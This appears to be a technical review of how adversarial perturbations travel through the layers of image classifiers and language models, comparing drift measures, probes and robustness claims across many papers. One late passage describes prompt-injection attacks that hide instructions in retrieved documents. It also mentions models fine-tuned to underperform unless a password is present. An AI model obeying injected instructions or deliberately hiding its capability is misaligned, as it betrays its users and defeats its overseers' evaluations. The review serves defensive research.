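# Tracking layer activations to locate adversarial and spurious features, and whether dimensionality explains robustness

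## What is being tracked, and what counts as an artefact

A deep neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers can record these numbers, called activations, while the network runs and compare them between inputs. They do this to find where in the network an error originates. For example, they may want to know why an image classifier with near-perfect test results fails on a picture after a change too small for a viewer to notice, or why it recognises cows on grass but not on sand. The activations also bear on whether the number of dimensions they occupy explains why some networks are harder to fool than others.

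### Recording activations

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and ten output scores, one per digit. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and gives a high number wherever the pixels beneath it match its pattern. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps the largest number in every 2-by-2 square.

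An image enters this network as 784 numbers. If the convolutions preserve width and height, the first convolutional layer outputs 25,088 numbers (28 × 28 × 32), which pooling cuts to 6,272. The second outputs 12,544, which pooling cuts to 3,136. The fully connected layer outputs 1,024. A layer's activation for an image is the vector of numbers it outputs for that image. Its representation of a collection of images is the collection of their activations.

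The weights stay fixed, so any difference between two recordings comes from the input. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) follows the usual procedure of running the clean and altered images under identical conditions, saving the full activations at every layer, and subtracting the clean activations from the altered ones position by position. The shift at layer l is δ(l) = h(l)(x′) − h(l)(x), where x is the clean input, x′ the altered one and h(l) the activation.

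A layer can enlarge this shift or shrink it. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a bound for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The length of δ(l) is at most σ times the length of δ(l−1), where σ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch any vector. If σ is below 1, the layer must shrink the shift. The paper also concludes that a layer with σ above 1 amplifies the shift, but the bound doesn't imply this. Such a layer can amplify a shift, but only if the shift points in a direction that the weights stretch.

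### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Much of the work on images uses the maximum norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. Mądry and colleagues set ε at 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. That is a large budget, but people can still read the digits because they are close to pure black and white. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range.

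*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. It then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient at each one. After every step it pulls the image back inside the budget. Attackers often start it from a random point within that budget.

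Goodfellow and colleagues also explained how such small changes can have a large effect. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's activation by ε · m · n. For a unit that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with ε at 0.3, that is about 235 times the average weight, while random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The possible shift grows with the number of pixels, even when the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same. The calculation is exact only for a linear unit, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to carry over, and they took the success of FGSM as evidence.

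Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The digit classifier scores 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples kept 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD with the same budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that any measured figure is an upper bound because an untried attack may be stronger. They measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks.

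Adversarial training replaces the clean training images with attacked ones. Each step attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images under their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem: find the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the correct label of image x and the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. Adding random noise to the images is a poor substitute for attacking them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples was 89.4% without defence, 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise, depending on the kind, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

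Trained against PGD, the digit classifier reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts. The study's best CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD. Networks have improved since these 2017 results, but Salvatore and colleagues still judged in March 2026 that none comes near the robustness of human vision.

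### Three things that go by the name of artefact

An attack on an image, such as a picture of a 3, disturbs the activations at each layer. Researchers have a clean copy of the image, so they can isolate the disturbance by subtracting the clean image's activations from the attacked image's. The disturbance disappears when the attacker's change is removed.

There is no such clean copy when a network has learned to rely on a spurious feature, which is a property that goes with the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, give the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture, so the network associates pasture with cows and fails on pictures of cows on sandy beaches. The beach pictures have not been altered. The fault is in the network's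 weights and is present for every input, including the many pasture photographs that the network classifies correctly. To find it, one must identify which activations respond to grass and show that the network's output depends on them. A person must also judge which features are part of a cow, and Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to make judgements of this kind.

"Artefact" also covers stray activations of very high magnitude. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and carry one vector, called a token, for each. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that around 2% of tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm, mainly in plain background. These tokens described the whole image better than their own patch. Such artefacts arise without an attacker and can occur even when the predicted label is correct.

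A search for "unusual activations" could turn up any of these, and their remedies have little in common. The categories of attack disturbance and learned cue may overlap, though. Salvatore and colleagues list, among existing explanations of adversarial examples, the theory that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that small changes can destroy. If that is right, some attacks work by manipulating cues the network learned from its training data.

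### Where a fault arises

Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a 3 so that a digit classifier labels it 8. One way to locate the fault is to find the first layer where the clean and attacked activations differ by more than some threshold. Researchers need a threshold because layer 1 receives the altered pixels, so its activations nearly always differ at least slightly. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, plotted activations from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for many clean and attacked images. The two sets of points already differed substantially after the first block of layers and hardly overlapped after the fourth.

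The answer also depends on the attack and the quantity compared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports the number of active features at each stage of a smaller network, ResNet-18, using an auxiliary network that separates activations into features. FGSM images activated about 1.3 times as many features as clean images at the first stage and 1.02 times as many at the last. For PGD images, the ratio was highest at the last stage, at 2.8.

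Another way to locate the fault is to find the layer where the activations start to indicate the wrong class. The attacked 3 may still be identifiable as a 3 from the activations of the first convolutional layer, but only as an 8 from those of the fully connected layer. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of a single layer.

One can also look for the layer where changing the network repairs the fault. Siddiqui and Breuel reset some blocks of a trained network and retrained them on attacked images while keeping the rest frozen. On CIFAR-10, the network became robust when they retrained the early blocks, but not when they retrained only the late ones. On ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes, the middle blocks mattered too.

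These measures need not identify the same layer. Distance includes movement in every direction, while the class depends on movement along the few directions that separate a 3 from an 8. A shift can therefore be present from layer 1 without changing the class until a later layer amplifies its component towards 8. Whether a repair works depends on how the later layers process the altered activations.

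The digit classifier illustrates the difficulty with the last point. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their adversarially trained version, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as thresholds that output zero for any pixel below a certain value, so a small enough change to a dark pixel has no effect beyond the first layer. When they built the modifications they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image, even though the repair had seemed easy to locate.

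Activation patching copies clean activations into the attacked run. In a plain chain of layers like this one, copying the complete clean output of any layer always restores the clean answer, because everything downstream depends only on that output. The test can distinguish between layers only if it restores part of the activation or if the network has connections that bypass the patched layer.

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured several of these locations within the same networks. They studied language models whose inputs contained typos and similar noise, so the result applies to attacked images only by analogy. In Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, restoring clean activations helped most at layers 1 to 8. The distance activations had moved distinguished inputs on which the noise caused errors from those on which it didn't only around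 layers 20 to 27. Adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to correct the damage, worked best at layers 27 to 31, where they gained a negligible 0.2 percentage points.

On the two models where patching worked reliably, it tended to help least at the layers that moved most (rank correlations of −0.72 to −0.88). But neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

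Labiosa and colleagues' explanation for the failed repairs seems plausible. Patching supplies the exact clean activation for one input, whereas an adapter applies a learned correction to all inputs, including clean ones, and an early adapter disturbs every layer after it. They did find that early adapters changed clean-input activations the most. Their stronger claim, that the layers flagged by the diagnostics are the worst places for an adapter, fits their results less well. In Phi-3.5, adapters within the first ten layers lowered performance by 0.9 to 1.4 points, while those in the worst window, which was somewhat deeper, lowered it by 5.3.

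Work on editing facts in language models supports the same conclusion, with an exception. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared where patching located a fact with where an edit could overwrite it. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between location and editing success of 0.98 in the model LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. So patching can find where an edit works, but whether it does has to be measured in each network.

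### Whether dimensionality explains robustness

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one per colour value, but photographs of cats vary along far fewer. Salvatore and colleagues estimate 10 to 20 dimensions for the natural images of a class, depending on the measure. One of their measures gives about 3,060 for the set of all inputs that a standard network assigns to the class with over 90% confidence. If the "cat" set fills nearly the whole space, then any picture of a dog lies close to some part of it, and a small change to the picture is enough to make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, they found that higher dimension correlated with lower robust accuracy.

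The theory predicts such a correlation, but so do other accounts. Adversarial training might lower dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms. Or robustness might itself lower the dimension, because a network that resists small changes to its input may give confident labels to fewer meaningless images.

The measurements of dimension and robustness also use related methods. To sample the "cat" set, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and climb the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. This procedure is closely related to PGD, so a network that hinders the attack could plausibly distort the sampling too. They also report that standard networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are 60 to 70% confident on the images they get right, so a 90% threshold is ordinary for the standard networks but unusually high for the robust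 ones. To show that dimension explains robustness, an experiment would have to change dimension while holding architecture, data and exposure to attacks fixed, and find that robustness changed with it.

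## Distances between clean and perturbed activations, layer by layer

An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels slightly but produces a wrong label, so somewhere in the network the disturbance must grow, or at least turn in a harmful direction. The obvious way to locate this change is to measure how far the activations move at each layer. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021) did this by eye in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*. They reduced each layer's activations to a single number per image, plotted clean and attacked images as lines running through the network, and looked for the layer where the lines diverged. Other researchers report distances, and their results depend heavily on how they scale those distances.

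### Measuring activation drift

1. Record the activations of a clean image and its attacked copy at each layer.
2. Compute the distance between the two.
3. Divide it by the typical distance between different clean images at that layer.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with random noise of the same size as the attack.

The scaled distance is the activation drift. A drift of 0.1 means the attack moved the image's activations a tenth of the typical distance between two unrelated images at that layer. The comparison with noise matters because any change to the input moves the activations, and if noise moves them just as far, the drift isn't evidence of anything specific to the attack.

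Most studies use one of two distances. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the length of the straight line between activations u and v. Cosine distance, 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones.

A small example shows why the scaling is necessary. Suppose a layer has two units, and three clean images have the activations (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 5). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5, so the average is 4. An attack moves the first image to (1, 2), a distance of 1, so the drift is 1/4 = 0.25. If the next layer multiplies everything by 10, the attacked image is 10 away from its clean copy, but the average distance between clean images is 40, so the drift is still 0.25. A plot of raw distances would show a tenfold amplification even though the layer only rescaled the activations.

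The multiplication does not change the cosine distance, which is 0.051 at both layers, but adding a constant does. If a third layer adds 100 to every number, all the Euclidean distances stay the same, yet the cosine distance between the clean and attacked image falls to about 0.001, because all the activations now point in nearly the same direction.

### Where convolutional networks amplify an attack

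The early studies disagree about where networks amplify the perturbation, partly because of how they calculate the distances. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, compared five convolutional networks (VGG-19, ResNet V2-50, SENet-154, Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201) on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They computed the attacks from the gradients of a different network, ResNet-18, using FGSM and two iterative versions of it, and averaged the distances over 1,000 images.

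Euclidean distance stayed small through the convolutional layers and then jumped at the last fully connected layer, which outputs the class scores. Cosine distance rose or fluctuated through the convolutional layers and fell almost to zero at that last layer, except in ResNet V2-50, where it persisted. ResNet V2-50 also had a smaller Euclidean distance at the last layer than the other networks.

Yoon and colleagues divided each distance by the number of elements in the layer, which probably exaggerates the jump. If an attack shifts every element by 0.1 in a layer of 20,000 elements and in a layer of 200, the Euclidean distances are 14.1 and 1.41. Dividing these by 20,000 and 200 makes the smaller layer seem to have moved ten times as far, although every element moved by the same amount. Dividing by the number of elements also doesn't correct for a layer whose values are larger.

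They inferred from the vanishing cosine distance that, in four of the networks, an attack mostly lengthens the vector of scores, and that the boundary between classes lies across that direction. This is hard to reconcile with how a classifier chooses its label. It picks the class with the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so lengthening alone can't cause an error. A large component shared by all the scores, like the added 100 in the example, could make the angle look negligible even though the ranking changed.

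The denoiser experiment is more informative about amplification. A denoiser is a separate network that cleans the image before the classifier receives it. On the more heavily perturbed FGSM images, two denoisers cut the mean squared pixel error from 13.4 to 7.4 and 8.5, but VGG-19's accuracy recovered only from 27.7% to 48.9% and 52.0%. In SENet-154, Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201, the distance at the last layer hardly shrank, because the earlier layers amplified what remained of the perturbation.

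In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied single channels, each the output of one filter across the whole image. They defined "neuron sensitivity" as the average absolute change in a channel's activations between clean and attacked images. To compare layers, they used a "sensitivity ratio", the total change in a channel divided by the total size of its clean activations.

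In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the ratio under PGD rose layer by layer, an effect Zhang and colleagues call error amplification. With a budget of 8/255, it went from 1.18 after the tenth convolution to 9.96 after the ReLU that follows, and from 1.88 after the thirteenth convolution to 15.83 after its ReLU. Judging by these ratios alone, the ReLU layers appear to cause the amplification.

But a ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, so it can't enlarge the difference between a clean activation and an attacked one. The ratio rises because its denominator, the total size of the clean activations, shrinks more than the change does. Take a channel with clean values −5, −4 and 1 and attacked values −4, −5 and 3. The total change is 4 and the clean values have a total size of 10, so the ratio is 0.4. After the ReLU, the clean values are 0, 0 and 1 and the attacked values are 0, 0 and 3. The change has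 halved to 2, but the clean total has fallen to 1, so the ratio is now 2. Channels that are close to zero on clean images will dominate an average of such ratios. The rise from one convolution to the next is better evidence of amplification, though it too depends on the size of the clean activations.

Zhang and colleagues also examined which channels moved, using attacks aimed at ten different target classes. The most sensitive channels were largely the same across targets in the early layers but differed in the late ones, so an early shift is of little use for predicting which wrong class the model will choose. Even near the output, how much a channel moved correlated only moderately with how much it contributed to the wrong class, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 across the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

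In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, which process CIFAR-10 images in three stages. They gave each image either an FGSM perturbation that fooled the network or uniform random noise of the same magnitude. In the first two stages, the distance from the clean activations mostly grew in both cases, but faster for the adversarial perturbation. In the third stage, the distance shrank for the noise but rose sharply near the end for the adversarial perturbation. They scaled the distances only by the size of the activation maps, but that scaling can't explain why one distance fell and the other rose at the same layers.

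To explain this, they approximate a layer's effect on a small enough disturbance as multiplication by a matrix. Singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular input directions, and the layer scales the k-th direction by a factor σₖ. A disturbance with components αₖ along these directions leaves the layer with length √(Σ αₖ²σₖ²). Suppose a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 5 and halves the other 99. Random noise of length 1, spread evenly over all 100 directions, comes out with a length of about 0.7, while an attack of the same initial length that lies entirely along the stretched direction comes out with a length of 5.

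Something like this seems to happen in ResNet-110. Late in the third stage, fewer directions have stretch factors above 1 than earlier in the network, but the adversarial disturbance grows most there. Rothauge and colleagues projected the disturbances onto the singular directions and found that the adversarial one was much more closely aligned with the most stretched direction in the final unit than in any earlier unit, while the random one showed no such alignment. Whether a layer amplifies therefore depends on the disturbance, and the same layer can damp noise and amplify an attack.

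Zhang and colleagues' results with Gaussian noise only partly fit this. In their undefended VGG-16, the ratio for noise peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, then climbed again through the rest of the network. The damping in the last stage may be specific to residual networks, or to how Rothauge and colleagues scaled their distances.

In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) divided the distance between clean and perturbed activations by the typical distance between images. They recorded activations at ten points in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, from the pixels to the final label. At each point, the typical distance was the average over all 42.9 million pairs of the 9,267 test images that the network had classified correctly. They attacked the network with FGSM and its iterated form BIM, both with a budget of 3/255, and with Carlini-Wagner,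 which searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

Drift mostly increased with depth under all three. The main exception was the output of the last linear layer, where average drift was lower than just before it. Yoon and colleagues found their explosion at that same layer. The networks and attacks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the explosion was due to scale.

Drift also grew differently across the layers for each attack. BIM's rose most smoothly. FGSM's jumped just after the last linear layer, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's jumped only at the very last step, where the network assigns a label. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the most successful, fooling the network on every image, but it moved the intermediate activations least of the three, which made it the hardest to detect by drift.

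Steinberg and Munro kept only the images on which an attack succeeded, which guarantees a large difference at the final label. FGSM failed on 1,557 of the 9,267 images. Comparing activation drift on those images with drift on the successful ones could have shown whether the effects of failed attacks stay small in every layer or grow just as much in harmless directions.

### Robust and standard networks compared

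Adversarial training reduces these distances. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG-16 had a sensitivity ratio of 0.66 after the last convolution, compared with 1.88 for the standard version. Its accuracy under the attack was 37.2%, while the standard version's was 0.1%.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared whole representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities among the activations of a set of clean images matches the pattern among those of the attacked images. If the rows of a matrix X are the activations of the clean images and the rows of Y are those of the attacked images, both centred on zero, linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that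 the two sets of activations match up to rotation and overall scale.

The experiments used Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s trained on two small subsets of ImageNet. In the standard networks, the representations of clean and attacked images remained similar through as much as the first third of the layers, then diverged until CKA was near zero at the end. In the adversarially trained networks, they stayed similar until about the last ten layers.

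The first of these results appears to conflict with Siddiqui and Breuel's plots, in which clean and attacked activations already differed substantially after the first block of a ResNet-50. The use of different measures may explain the conflict. CKA centres each set of activations before comparing them, so if an attack shifted every image's activations by the same amount in the same direction, a plot would show two separate clusters but CKA would still be 1.

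High similarity doesn't guarantee correct answers either. The attack roughly halved the robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, from 87.6% on clean test images to 44.2% on attacked ones, yet most of its layers show almost no divergence. Either the damage is confined to the last few layers, or it lies in directions that CKA is insensitive to. Cianfarani and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting parts of a representation that matter for accuracy barely changed CKA, although they don't think this affects their use of it.

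On clean images, robust and standard networks of the same architecture had very different representations. Within a robust network, even distant layers resembled each other, as if the layers had specialised less. This similarity increased as Cianfarani and colleagues raised the perturbation budget used in training from 2/255 to 16/255, and widening the network hardly reduced it.

The difference between standard and robust networks also affects whether an attack computed for one network works on another. Standard networks kept only 2% to 15% accuracy on attacks computed for other standard networks, but 59% to 79% on attacks computed for robust ones. When Cianfarani and colleagues ran the attacks computed for robust networks through both kinds of network, the two sets of representations differed sharply, starting just after the input.

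### Language models

An attacker can change an image's pixels slightly, but in text must replace whole tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads as units. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced such changes through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. They tested typos, shuffled tokens, synonyms and a version of HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to find replacements that most worsen the model's predictions. As a control, they put a random token in each place where HotFlip had replaced one.

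With up to 30% of tokens replaced, HotFlip raised GPT-2's average loss per token from 3.9 on clean text to 11.0, while the random control raised it to 8.5. HotFlip also lowered the CKA between clean and perturbed activations more than the control did. Chan and colleagues found the effect on loss in all six models but compared activations only in GPT-2. Because the control changes the same positions, the result supports the finding from image networks that an attack disturbs activations more than an equally large random change.

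Chan and colleagues also found cases where internal and external measures disagreed. They estimated how much each perturbation changed the activations' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the activations lie. Random token replacement changed it more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but at a 30% replacement rate, the GPT-2 models' loss rose by 0.86 less than the Qwen models' loss. The two families split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, and neither family is clearly more robust.

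Typos also complicate any matched comparison, because a misspelt word can break into more tokens than the correct one. The fortieth token of the perturbed text may then no longer correspond to the fortieth of the clean text. CKA was lowest for typos and random character changes, but Chan and colleagues warn that these values reflect both real changes in representation and misaligned tokens.

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) compared the overall shapes of two clouds of activations without matching individual points. They studied six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters under prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in a document the model retrieves. Their method, persistent homology, links any two points closer than a threshold and gradually raises that threshold. It records when separate clusters merge and when loops of linked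 points form and fill in.

With poisoned inputs, clusters merged at larger distances and fewer loops formed, which means the activations were more dispersed and had less fine structure. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", a somewhat confusing name because the points lie further apart. They report the same pattern in two models they had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

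A classifier that used only the topological summaries separated clean from poisoned groups perfectly at all five layers tested in the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, including the first. Linear classifiers on the raw activations reached 87% to 99.5% at the first layer and at least 99.5% from the eighth onwards. These figures don't show that the topological method is better, because it labelled groups of 4,096 activations while the linear classifiers labelled one input at a time. The groups must also have overlapped heavily, because Fay and colleagues drew 64 groups for each condition, or about 262,000 activations, from about 62,000 examples.

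A more basic problem is that poisoned inputs contain an extra instruction and clean ones don't, so a difference at the first layer could simply reflect the different text. The labels record whether the instruction was present, not whether the model obeyed it. To find the layer where the model starts to follow the injected instruction, one would have to compare poisoned inputs that succeeded with poisoned inputs that failed.

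### Drift and accuracy in 48 small networks

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tested 48 small MNIST classifiers and reported that ranking defences from least to most drift can give the opposite order to ranking them from most to least accurate under attack. This suggests that drift alone does not measure robustness.

Each network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and trained on 1,000 images. Three networks trained on clean images. The other 45 trained on images perturbed by one of three attacks, with three random starts for each attack at each of five budgets ε. All three attacks take a single step along the gradient g of the loss but scale it differently. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. The ℓ2 attack adds ε · g/‖g‖₂, so the whole change has Euclidean length ε. The ℓ∞ attack adds ε · g/‖g‖∞, which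 moves the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and all others by less.

Ismalej and colleagues measured drift at the second hidden layer as the mean shift divided by the median distance between clean images. When they tested each network on the attack it had trained on, the ℓ∞-trained networks looked most robust, losing 9 percentage points of accuracy at the second-highest budget, against 19 for the FGSM-trained networks and 22 for the ℓ2-trained ones. But the ℓ∞-trained networks also had the largest average drift of the three defences, 0.153.

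The two halves of this comparison use different attacks. The accuracy figures come from each network's own attack, while the drift is an average over all three. And the attacks are far from equally hard. FGSM and ℓ∞ had the same nominal ε of 16/255, but FGSM's changes had an average Euclidean length of 1.33 and the ℓ∞ attack's only 0.32. The undefended networks lost 60 points of accuracy under FGSM and 13 under ℓ∞. Ismalej and colleagues point out this inequality themselves, and their full results allow a fairer comparison, with every network facing every attack:

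| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under ℓ2 | Under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.3% | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 90.7% | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| ℓ2 | 91.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 90.9% | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained networks are the least accurate of the three defences under every attack, including ℓ∞ attacks. They are also the least accurate at every budget except the very lowest, where the defences barely differ. ℓ∞ training was therefore the weakest defence by both accuracy and drift.

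Accuracy loss and drift also agree when both are measured under each network's own attack, at least for the two defences at the extremes. In the raw activations, at the budget shown in the table, the ℓ∞-trained networks drifted by 0.072 under ℓ∞ and the FGSM-trained networks by 0.145 under FGSM, and the ℓ∞-trained networks also lost less accuracy. The order reverses only when accuracy is taken from one set of attacks and drift from another.

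The two training methods still differ in how much they reduce drift relative to lost accuracy. At the highest budget, under FGSM, FGSM training reduced the loss of accuracy from 86 points to 33 and the drift from 0.414 to 0.206. Training on ℓ∞ achieved about half of that reduction in drift (to 0.300) but only a quarter of the reduction in lost accuracy (to 72 points). A defence can thus reduce drift considerably while preventing few of the errors.

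All of these results come from single-step attacks. The apparent stability of the FGSM-trained networks might not hold under a stronger attack, just as the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did not hold under PGD. Most of the drift figures also come from a three-dimensional embedding that explicitly ties each clean image to its attacked copy, although Ismalej and colleagues give the raw distances too. Because the study reports drift from only one layer, it can't show where the defences begin to differ. Its best-supported finding is only that no defended network drifted further than the undefended one in any of the 45 comparisons.

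### Why a large drift need not change the answer

The network computes the score of class k from the last hidden layer's activation h as wₖ · h + bₖ, where wₖ is the class's weight vector and bₖ is a constant. Suppose it labels an image as a 3, and the score for 3 exceeds the score for 8 by a margin m. A shift δ in h makes the score for 8 overtake the score for 3 only if (w₈ − w₃) · δ is greater than m. The shortest shift that closes the margin has length m/‖w₈ − w₃‖ and points along w₈ − w₃.

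Suppose the margin is 4, the length of w₈ − w₃ is 2, and clean images typically lie 20 apart. A shift must then be longer than 2, which is a drift of 2/20 = 0.1, before the score for 8 can exceed the score for 3. If the drift is below the corresponding threshold for every class other than 3, the label can't change. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the direction of the shift. An attack that shifts the activation along w₈ − w₃ succeeds with a drift just over 0.1, while a shift at right angles to w₈ − w₃ could have a drift of 1 and leave the margin at 4.

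With ten classes, the differences between the classes' weight vectors span at most nine directions. A layer of 64 units, like the one Ismalej and colleagues measured, therefore has at least 55 directions in which activations can move without changing the ranking of the scores. Euclidean drift includes movement in those directions too.

A small shift at this layer can therefore rule out a change of label, but a large shift doesn't prove that the label changed. Small shifts are weaker evidence at earlier layers, because later layers can amplify them. If each of ten later layers can double a vector's length, the threshold for ruling out a label change has to be 1,024 times smaller, and few real shifts would fall below it. Testing whether an early shift points towards the wrong class requires a different tool, such as a linear probe.

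## What each layer still says about the class of an attacked input

Researchers decode the class from each layer to find out whether an attacked image's activations drift towards the wrong class. They record a layer's activations for clean training images and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from those activations alone, keeping the network's weights fixed. Then they apply the classifier to the activations of attacked images and note at which layer the decoded class changes.

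Most studies use one of two simple classifiers. A linear probe scores every class with g(h) = Wh + b, where h is the activation and W and b are learned from clean images. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training and returns the most common label among the k clean activations closest to h.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

If a probe trained on a layer's activations from clean inputs also correctly classifies those from attacked inputs, the layer still carries enough information to identify the original class, though later layers may not use it.

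Suppose a layer has two units, and its activation is (1, 1) for every clean 3 and (−1, −1) for every clean 8. A probe that uses only the first unit classifies every clean image correctly, and so does one that uses only the second. The network's later layers happen to depend on the second unit, so an attack that moves a 3 to (1, −1) makes the network classify it as an 8. The first probe still classifies the attacked image as a 3, while the second classifies it as an 8. A nearest-neighbour classifier produces a tie, because (1, −1) is equally far from both groups.

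Both probes are equally accurate on the clean data, so the layer where the decoded class changes depends partly on which such probe the training produced. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the layer has lost the class information. In the example, the second probe misclassifies the attacked image even though the first unit still indicates a 3.

### Where the decoded class changes

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a linear probe on each layer of a ResNet-152 image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They then attacked 128 images with a budget of 8/255, targeting the output of the full network. On clean images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. The attacks lowered this accuracy only slightly, except in the very last layers. The probability that the probes gave to the attacker's chosen class also rose only in those layers. By this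 measure, when the network labels an attacked image of a dog as a car, its activations still resemble those for a dog through most of the layers.

The workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports the same effect in the same kind of network. Its title slightly overstates the effect, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan's measurements show the attack fooling several of the last layers.

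Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes. At each of several depths, they looked for image changes within the same budget that would make that one probe fail, and succeeded on all 512 images. They then checked the probes at every other layer. Attacks on early layers mainly affected early layers, and the same pattern held for middle and late layers.

A network computes its late activations from its middle ones. If a middle probe covers the full output of a block of layers, information about the true class must have passed through that output even though the probe misclassified every image. The later layers must therefore depend on directions that the probe doesn't use, as in the two-unit example.

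Probes close to the output probably resemble the network's final classifier more than early probes do, so an attack on the classifier would be more likely to fool them. It is therefore hard to tell from probe accuracy how much of the main result, the sharp change at the end of the network, is due to this resemblance and how much to a change in the representation.

Probes for single concepts show a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Preliminary experiments used a fruit and vegetable classifier built on CLIP's image encoder, with separate probes for properties such as "yellow" and "sphere" at each layer. In one example, repeated FGSM steps changed the classifier's label for a lemon to tomato. At layer 11, the encoder's last, the "ovaloid" probe gradually stopped responding and the "sphere" probe began to respond. At layers 0 and 6, the "sphere" probe's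 output stayed the same. When the target was a banana, the "yellow" probe didn't change at any of these three layers, which makes sense because both fruits are yellow.

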